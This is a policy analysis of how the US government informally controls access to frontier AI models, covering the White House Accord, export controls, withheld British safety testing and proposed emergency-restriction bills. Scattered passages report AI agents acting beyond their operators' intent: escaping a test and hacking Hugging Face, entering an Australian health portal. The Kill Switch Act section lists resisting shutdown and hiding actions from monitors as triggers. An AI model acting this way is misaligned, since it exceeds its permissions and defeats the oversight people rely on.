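When Anthropic released its current model, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, it invited organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access. Everyone else can use the safeguarded version, Fable 5.2. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier of its cyber programme jointly with the government. "Jointly" might mean that officials check names against intelligence records and pass on any concerns, or that they can veto an applicant. A rejected applicant would have no obvious way to find out which.

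### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Each company promised to maintain controls on its models during training and use, have an internal team check them, hire an independent outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the process. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and stop models from hacking into systems by themselves, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. These promises cover the companies' own conduct and do not give officials a say over which customers get access.

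Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It set no penalties and did not settle who would choose the auditors or what standards they would apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the Accord created no new regulatory requirements. The signatories did say that it might later make sense to write the steps into law.

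Within about two months, the promises had deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that, according to the White House, the six companies (with SpaceX now in place of xAI, which it owns) had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company that missed the deadline would still face no fine, but it would have broken a public promise to the president and might have to explain itself to investors who had relied on that promise.

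### Why companies agree without an order

Some of the cooperation is probably voluntary. Anthropic had offered to help governments assess Mythos before any official objected to its plans. OpenAI began showing the administration its new model before the June action against Anthropic, according to Axios' source. Developers can also gain from talking to intelligence agencies, which know more than they do about foreign hackers.

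Companies also had reasons to fear refusing. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that developers saw a need to cooperate to avoid more draconian steps, and people at leading AI companies told the outlet they were working with the White House on its new effort. In August a source said the framework depended on companies that wanted to stay in the government's "good graces". Mondaq's legal analysis *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* concluded that participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stayed out could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation.

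The government is also a large customer, and the Pentagon had shown that it would punish a supplier over contract terms when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Congress wrote the laws behind such designations to protect government systems from adversaries who might use a supplier's products for sabotage or spying. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the label in a dispute with Anthropic, an American company, over how the military could use its model, and moved to remove the company from all military work.

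*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. It also treats the June export controls as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. The controls came as Anthropic and other AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public (Insurance Journal, 2026). Losing its best product for a few weeks can badly hurt a company at that stage, even if it would eventually win in court.

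Anthropic's experience shows how slow and uncertain that route is. It had to challenge the designation in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, and challenges under one of them go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In August a federal judge in Northern California ruled that the Pentagon's measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit issued a conflicting ruling. Seven months after Hegseth's ultimatum, the courts had still not settled whether the government could treat Anthropic this way. Another developer deciding how to answer a request would have to assume that a lawsuit might take at least as long.

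### The request to pause cryptography research

The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptographic systems. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

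In a joint statement on 5 December the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They may have agreed to more in private, but on the public record the NSA got the secrecy it wanted without the halt. The companies gave up little by keeping the findings secret, since publishing them could have helped criminals before anyone had replaced the weak systems. They would have given up much more by stopping the research, and competitors elsewhere could have carried on. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser similarly argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies.

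The NSA's motives are hard to judge here, as they are with software flaws, because the agency both protects the government's secrets and reads other people's messages. A weakness in encryption puts those secrets at risk but also makes the messages easier to read.

The episode, considered alongside the year's earlier disputes, suggests that companies can safely resist some requests, though by 5 December the NSA had had little time to react.

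| Request | Company's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, early 2026: allow any lawful use of Claude | Anthropic refused | Supply chain designation |
| White House, April: hold off adding 70 organisations | Anthropic held off | Larger expansion five weeks later |
| Administration, June: fix or withdraw Fable 5 | Anthropic refused, according to Sacks | Export controls for 18 days |
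| White House, June: limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI agreed | Public release 13 days later |
| NSA, December: pause cryptography research | Both companies restricted access to findings but announced no pause | No reported penalty by 5 December |

In the two cases where officials say a company refused outright, the government used a legal power against it. Five cases cannot prove a policy, especially since different officials made the requests, Anthropic disputes the administration's account of the Fable episode, and Lutnick may have acted because of the reported bypass rather than a refusal. But a company's lawyers could still advise it to agree without such proof.

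### When does a request become unlawful pressure?

Officials may make requests of companies, criticise them and argue hard, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to make a private company suppress someone else's speech. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* in 1963. A Rhode Island state commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and a police officer then visited to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The state argued that the commission had only given advice, which distributors could ignore. The Court disagreed, because people do not lightly ignore public officials' thinly veiled threats of prosecution. It also objected that the commission gave publishers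 no hearing and that no judge supervised its decisions.

The Court applied the same rule in *NRA v. Vullo* in 2024. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had privately told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that, if this was true, the group had a valid First Amendment claim. A court should ask whether the official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably convey a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts had looked at four things:

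- the official's wording and tone
- whether the official had power over the recipient
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences

On this test the GPT-5.6 request is a borderline case. Lutnick had power over OpenAI, and he had used the same power against Anthropic 12 days before he spoke to Altman. But nobody has reported that he or anyone else threatened OpenAI, and Altman described the talks as collaborative. A court would also ask whether officials were trying to suppress speech. They were worried about what the model could do to computer networks, not about opinions it might express. Judges have not settled how far the First Amendment protects access to a model. John Coleman of FIRE, a free-speech group, called the government's moves a "power grab" over an expressive technology (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about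 GPT 5.6*).

The cryptography request raises a stronger free-speech claim, because it would stop researchers from investigating a subject and publishing what they learn. The government's reply would also be stronger, since premature publication could expose military and banking systems. As with GPT-5.6, nobody has reported an explicit threat.

A company that has decided to cooperate is unlikely to sue, but an organisation that wanted a restricted model might be able to challenge the pressure on its developer. In *Bantam Books* the publishers brought the case, although the commission had written to the distributor. The organisation would have to prove that the pressure caused its exclusion. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to federal pressure on social media companies because the companies had their own reasons for removing posts and the plaintiffs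 could not show that the pressure was the cause. A customer shut out of GPT-5.6 could have shown this fairly easily, since OpenAI announced that it was limiting the preview at the government's request. But the case, like Legion's lawsuit over Fable 5, would probably have become moot before a judge could rule.

A plaintiff who wins on the law may still get no remedy against the official. After *Vullo* returned to the appeals court, the judges dismissed the claim against Vullo in 2025 because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

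### Is this licensing under another name?

In a licensing system, the law forbids an activity without permission, and an official grants or refuses permission under a stated test. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has built the functional equivalent for frontier models, with officials deciding what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may have it. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, and that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It worries that a president could misuse the arrangement in secret, for instance by treating one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's, but offers no evidence that officials have done this.

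Critics on the right make a similar charge. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in private. He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. Sacks warned that limiting access to the best American models departed from Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

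The charge that these arrangements are not voluntary in practice fits the GPT-5.6 preview well, because OpenAI had a finished product it wanted to sell and held it back until officials were satisfied. The charge is weaker for access to the most sensitive versions of Mythos. Anthropic would restrict those models without any pressure, so officials are sharing in decisions about access that the company would make anyway. The charge does not apply to most of the AI industry, because the framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models and less advanced closed ones.

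The main argument for informal cooperation is speed. Mythos reached the government in April, OpenAI had a comparable model by June, and Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 within weeks, and OpenAI lost 13 days of general sales. A formal licensing agency could easily have taken longer, and the cost of applying might have kept smaller developers out of the market. Informal rules are also easier to abandon if they prove mistaken, and Commerce dropped its controls on Anthropic once officials were satisfied with the new safeguards.

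That argument is convincing for the weeks after a surprising new model appears. But by December officials had had eight months to write down how a hospital or a software company becomes a trusted partner, and they could have done so without revealing anything about the NSA's tests. Because they insist that they approve nothing, they also won't explain their decisions to those left out. A formal licensing agency would normally give a rejected applicant written reasons, and the applicant could challenge the refusal in court.

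## Who decides about access for other countries?

An American bank that cannot get a restricted model can complain to its own government, while a bank in Frankfurt needs its government to persuade the American one. The leading closed models are American and customers never hold a copy, so if officials in Washington order or persuade the developer to close foreign accounts, the service stops abroad almost at once, even if it runs in a European data centre. In June Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide within hours of the Commerce Department's letter, according to the senators' August letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand.

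The foreign companies and agencies that joined Glasswing in June therefore keep their access only as long as both Anthropic and the US government allow it. In September even Britain, which had closer working ties with the American developers than almost any other country, lost access to a new model.

### What Britain's institute does

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to measure what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards hold. Kanishka Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as minister for AI, that it had over a hundred technical staff. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes it as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. Developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements.

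Early access let the UK government warn businesses quickly. Eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the government told business leaders in an open letter that AISI had found the model substantially better at hacking than any it had tested before. AISI also estimated that the abilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Later that month Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release.

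### The dispute of September 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, but not to AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had the model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) presented the decision to withhold the model as the company's own.

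On 24 September, Politico gave a different explanation, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices behind the GPT-5.6 request. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

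The evidence for this request is stronger than the evidence for the April worry about computing power. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that Politico had two anonymous sources, including the official who defended the policy. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

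It is less certain whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that it did, while Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, says some British officials suspected an American request in early September but could not confirm it. Anthropic's announcement of the model supports their suspicion, because the company wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

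The official's claim about every new model does not clearly fit OpenAI's behaviour. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The Americans may have finished testing Astra first, or the policy may have been looser than the official suggested.

Mythos 5.1 is the only model AISI is confirmed to have missed. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's story, but ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* does not establish whether AISI had tested them. Mythos 5.1 was an important model to miss because it has looser safeguards than Anthropic's public models, so testers can measure its hacking skill with less interference from the filters.

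AISI lost a modest amount of knowledge through the delay itself. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks would lengthen by about a fifth in the six weeks between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the October reversal. Missing the chance to test before release may matter more, because a developer can fix faults found at that stage before any customer has the model.

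On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request after lobbying by Narayan, who announced the next day that AISI was testing the latest models. He credited talks with American officials and developers, including some at a meeting King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

Narayan named only one of the models under test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his speech does not show that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg pressed Narayan on how long the arrangement would last, he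 said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Why Washington might limit its allies

The administration's stated reason was that American agencies should secure their own systems before partners get the model. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it gave defenders a head start in April, but the White House decided who went first by nationality. The administration's reason could justify making foreign customers wait a few weeks. It is a weaker reason to keep out a testing body, which endangers American systems only if it leaks the model's findings or loses control of the model.

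Losing control is a realistic concern. AISI published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, and Narayan told Parliament that AISI was among the organisations that had reported agents taking actions their operators did not intend. But OpenAI and Anthropic reported such incidents too, and an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal in June. If such incidents disqualified an organisation from access, they would disqualify the American developers as well.

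Withholding models could also give Washington bargaining power, although the official who spoke to Politico did not give this as a reason. Allies clearly value access. Japan's government pressed Washington on behalf of its banks in May, and Britain assigned a minister to the issue in September. Washington could ask for concessions on trade or AI rules in return for access. Its bargaining power would weaken once developers in other countries had comparable models.

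Officials may want American organisations to benefit first. Part of the official's answer to Politico was "Because they're American companies", and British officials described a "wider protectionist shift" to the Financial Times. An American bank that scans its code six weeks before a British rival is safer for those six weeks, but the delay leaves the British bank's American customers exposed.

### Why limiting them could backfire

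British ministers base their case mainly on shared defence. When the UK government announced an agreement on AI security with Australia, Narayan said that no country could tackle these risks alone. According to Minval Politika, the European Commission made a similar argument after the June shutdown, calling security a common problem and warning against measures that discriminate against partners. Hackers who break into an allied ministry or supplier can steal American secrets there or use the connection to reach American networks.

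Britain can also point to how it uses AI's findings. In two government pilots, frontier AI helped officials find and deal with more than a thousand vulnerabilities, and the government's central monitoring service has cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune. An ally that repairs its systems this quickly helps reduce the backlog of unrepaired flaws.

There would also be less independent testing. If only American agencies test a model before release, foreign governments have to rely on the developer and on officials who often publish nothing, as with the Fable 5 bypass. AISI publishes many of its results, and a second team may find faults that the first one missed, which benefits American users as much as British ones.

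Allies who fear another cut-off may look for other suppliers. The day after the June order, an *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026) called on the Australian government to act. RUSI warned that the order showed allied users could lose a frontier model overnight. RUSI also listed efforts to reduce dependence, including a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and a plan by BAE Systems, Thales UK and others for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model.

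Building a rival to Mythos would be very expensive. The minister who addressed the Lords in June said Britain was investing £1.6 billion in its own AI capabilities. That would cover less than two months of the payments Anthropic agreed to make to SpaceX for computing power. For most countries, adopting an open-weight model would be far cheaper, and many of the best are Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI. If allies make the same choice, Washington will have less influence over what they use and American developers will have fewer customers.

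### What other governments can do by law

Foreign governments have more power to keep a model out of their markets, or to stop their own technology from leaving, than to make an American company serve them.

| Government | Can it compel access? | Can it restrict a model? | Does the power mention compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, for the Commission's own evaluations | Yes, on the EU market | Yes, the amount used in training |
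| Britain | No | Not through AISI | No |
| China (draft rules) | No | Yes, when a Chinese developer exports it | Yes, as a technology to control |

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that a company supplies on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

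Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If it finds a problem, it can use Article 93 to ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Act calls these demands "requests", but they are very different from the White House's requests because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

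The Commission can take a model off the European market, but it cannot order a release, and developers do not need its approval before they release one. Article 92 gives it access to models only to evaluate them, so it could not use that article to get Mythos for a Spanish hospital.

The Commission probably could not have used Article 92 to test Mythos 5.1 in September, because Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations and so had arguably not put it on the EU market. The Commission has a much stronger claim to examine the Fable models, which Anthropic sells widely. If the US government forbade such an examination, Anthropic would have to disobey either Washington or the Commission, or stop selling the models in Europe.

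RUSI considers the European approach more accountable than the American one, because the Commission's powers rest on a published law while the NSA's threshold for covered models is classified. RUSI also notes that developers are reluctant to give the Commission's AI Office access because it is a regulator. AISI may get models more readily because it has no power to punish anyone.

**Britain.** AISI has no statutory power to require access to a model or to stop a release. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give it such powers. Clark, answering for the government, said existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, concluded that AISI still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation (MLex, *UK AI model testing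 leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026).

Narayan promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Britain's Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers restrict only what leaves the country, so it could not have helped AISI to get Mythos 5.1.

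On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a developer would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. Foreigners could still use such a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

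The exemption for remote use is the opposite of what Commerce did in June, when it treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 on Anthropic's machines as an export. Under the Chinese draft, a company in Brazil could keep sending requests to a restricted model in China, but the developer would need permission to install that model in a Brazilian data centre. A Brazilian company that had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it whatever Beijing decided. Its access to future models would be less certain, because even simplified licensing lets officials delay or refuse approval.

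The EU measure uses training compute as a rough sign of how capable a model may be, and the Chinese measure lists cluster technology as something worth keeping from rivals. Neither would give officials a reason to turn away foreign users because a developer lacked the computing power to serve them.

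## What rules have been proposed for these decisions?

Since June 2026, Anthropic, several members of Congress and the Center for American Progress have proposed rules for when the US government may restrict an AI model. Congress had passed none of them by early December. The proposals mainly address catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that kills dozens of people. They differ most in how fast an official could act and how soon a judge would review the decision.

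### The proposals and their status

On 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5, Dario Amodei published an essay on AI policy. 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* quotes him as writing that the government should be able to block or deter a model's deployment "if it is determined, in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted to make testing mandatory, and Rozenshtein notes that he wanted to protect companies from "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". With the essay, Anthropic (2026) released a longer framework that gives lawmakers several enforcement options.

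Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico revealed the draft on 16 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described it as an early, private draft.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft. Two other House members, the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, put forward the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed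 that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Neither bill has left committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before it adjourns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan outlined a rewritten FRONTIER Act on 19 November but had not released its text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that fails to pass by early January must start again in a new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Semafor reported that three senators, including Majority Leader John Thune, were also drafting a bill in September but had not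 published it.

The table compares the proposals, using the July text of the two House bills.

| Proposal | Who could restrict a model | Required finding | Longest restriction | Role of the courts | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | A government agency, perhaps only by suing | Missing or poor evaluations, or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe | Until the developer corrects the fault | Fast review, or a ruling before any penalty | Test results, risk reports and outside reviews |
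| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Up to the judge | Decide every case | Safety plans and reports on new models |
| Great American AI Act draft | Nobody clearly | None stated | None stated | None stated | Safety plans and reports on new models |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Present or impending risk on the same scale | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Review final orders | Final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order |
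| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary | A serious incident that has already happened | No limit | Review on appeal | No duty to publish orders |
| Center for American Progress | The executive branch | Not defined | "Temporary" | Review, with a possible override by Congress | Mandatory disclosure |

### Evidence for a restriction

Most proposals rely on outside evaluators, because officials cannot observe what happens inside a company. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours, and Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that the evaluators would need no government licence, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome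 audits. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects his and other reactions.

The draft Great American AI Act would license the auditors that AI developers hire. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a developer's safeguards inadequate. Officials could penalise a developer for refusing to hire an auditor, but one that hired an auditor and ignored the advice might face no penalty.

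The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would fill this gap by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders. Auditors would have 72 hours to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, who would have to put the facts and reasons for a final order in writing. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", so officials could meet the test for a model that had been on sale for months, without showing that an attack was about to happen.

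An order could apply to particular people or categories of people as well as to a whole model. In April, Commerce could have used this power to stop Anthropic from admitting the 70 organisations, but it would have had to explain how their access created a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

The bill would have been harder to apply to the Fable 5 dispute. It covers help with cyber weapons that "is not publicly available", and Anthropic said that several weaker models could write the same exploit. But the bill exempts public information only if people can find it somewhere other than in an AI model of this kind. Commerce could argue that a rival chatbot's answers don't make the help publicly available, and Anthropic could argue that they do.

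The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let officials act only after an incident. Qualifying incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing goals that nobody gave it, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's financial threshold. An official who feared that new users might misuse Mythos would have to wait until an incident occurred. The Hugging Face breach might not qualify, because it began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

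Critics think the billion-dollar threshold is too high. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that Anthropic's draft would not let the government block a model that might kill only a few people, or one that criminals used for fraud. Baker Botts notes that the leading companies have disclosed no incident that caused damage on that scale. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company had taken the threshold from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it.

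A high threshold could also leave decisions about access as informal as they are now, because officials who could not prove a catastrophic risk could still call a developer and ask it to wait. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer sue if officials imposed a restriction on catastrophic-risk grounds without following the Act's procedure, but a developer that had decided to cooperate would have no reason to sue.

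### Time limits and court review

Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency would unfold as follows:

1. Commerce serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. It must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, Commerce must issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
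4. Commerce can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, each time making a new finding on the current facts.

Each order would have to state what would end it, and Commerce would have to answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would be a great improvement on the letter of June 2026. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with that letter, and when Commerce lifted the controls it kept the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change", without defining those circumstances. But under the bill, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until Commerce issued a final one. The June controls lasted 18 days, so they would have ended before Anthropic could argue in court that the facts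 did not justify them. Commerce would have had to send the order to Congress within three days, but it would have had to publish only its decision to lift the order.

The Kill Switch Act would let a company challenge an order in court sooner. The company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, and the request would fail if the department didn't answer within five days. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. But the order would stay in force during the challenge and have no expiry date.

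Neither House bill would clearly rule out another letter like Lutnick's. The FRONTIER Act would be the only route for restrictions based on an imminent catastrophic risk, but Commerce could cite another reason, such as the danger of a foreign military-intelligence service using a model. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen Commerce's power to do so by extending export controls to remote use. Anthropic's draft would reportedly bar every agency except Commerce from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. The Center for American Progress's proposal would cover those powers too, by requiring disclosure and court review "regardless of the authority used".

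### Are courts too slow for a cyber emergency?

Anthropic wants a court to decide before the government can halt a model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the government must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue later. Cimino compared the proposed court orders to those for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Thezvi points out that the workplace safety law already allows something close to acting first, because a judge can grant a temporary order without notice to the employer.

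A court can therefore move quickly if the law does not require too much proof at the start. Anthropic's draft appears to require a lot of proof. According to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, officials would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would also have to weigh the harm to the developer, but would not be required to weigh the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin thinks this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

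Bullock wrote that people who take AI risks seriously might still want a weaker emergency power if they did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raises the same concern about the Kill Switch Act, since the Trump administration would decide when to use it.

Anthropic's framework contains a better compromise than its draft bill. In an emergency, the agency could impose a provisional measure that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Officials could stop a model within hours, as Commerce did in June, but would have to justify this to a judge soon afterwards. If the period were two weeks, a court would have ruled on the June order before the government withdrew it.

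### Secrecy, favouritism and large companies

Published orders could reveal how the government learned of a threat. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce remove such details if it explained what kind of information it had removed and why. Congress could receive a classified annex. At hearings, however, Commerce would have to show the developer "all information" behind the order, with no exception for classified evidence. An official with a spy's report about a planned attack might have to reveal it to the company or leave it out of the case. Congress could solve this by letting a judge or lawyers with security clearances examine such evidence.

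Too much secrecy makes favouritism easier. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. Written reasons would help a court detect this, but Anthropic's framework goes further by requiring the agency to hold all models of equivalent ability to the same standards. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to explain in June why it restricted Anthropic's models but not others with similar hacking abilities.

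Strict rules can also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford the lawyers and tests. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its dominance. The House bills are less open to this charge than a licensing system would be, because neither requires permission before a release and the heaviest duties fall on the largest companies. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed auditors only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Emergency orders could still apply to a smaller company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

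The proposals give customers much less protection. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the developer could ask for a hearing or apply to have an order lifted. The Kill Switch Act would require the developer to notify users where practicable, but would give them no right to object. A hospital that officials left off a list of approved users would still have no procedure to find out why.

### A rule for scarce computing capacity

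None of these proposals would let officials deny users access to a model because its developer lacked computing power. The Kill Switch Act mentions compute allocation only as something a company could reduce to slow a dangerous model. The Great American AI Act draft would create a national resource to expand capacity for AI research, but would not decide who gets a commercial model. The FRONTIER Act's bar on other kinds of action would not apply, because a shortage of computing power is not a catastrophic risk.

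Nobody has proposed the following rule, which is inferred from how queues behave and from the events of 2026. Officials could ask a developer to delay new users for lack of capacity only if they could produce measurements, show that giving the government priority would not protect it, set an end date and pay for the capacity they wanted.

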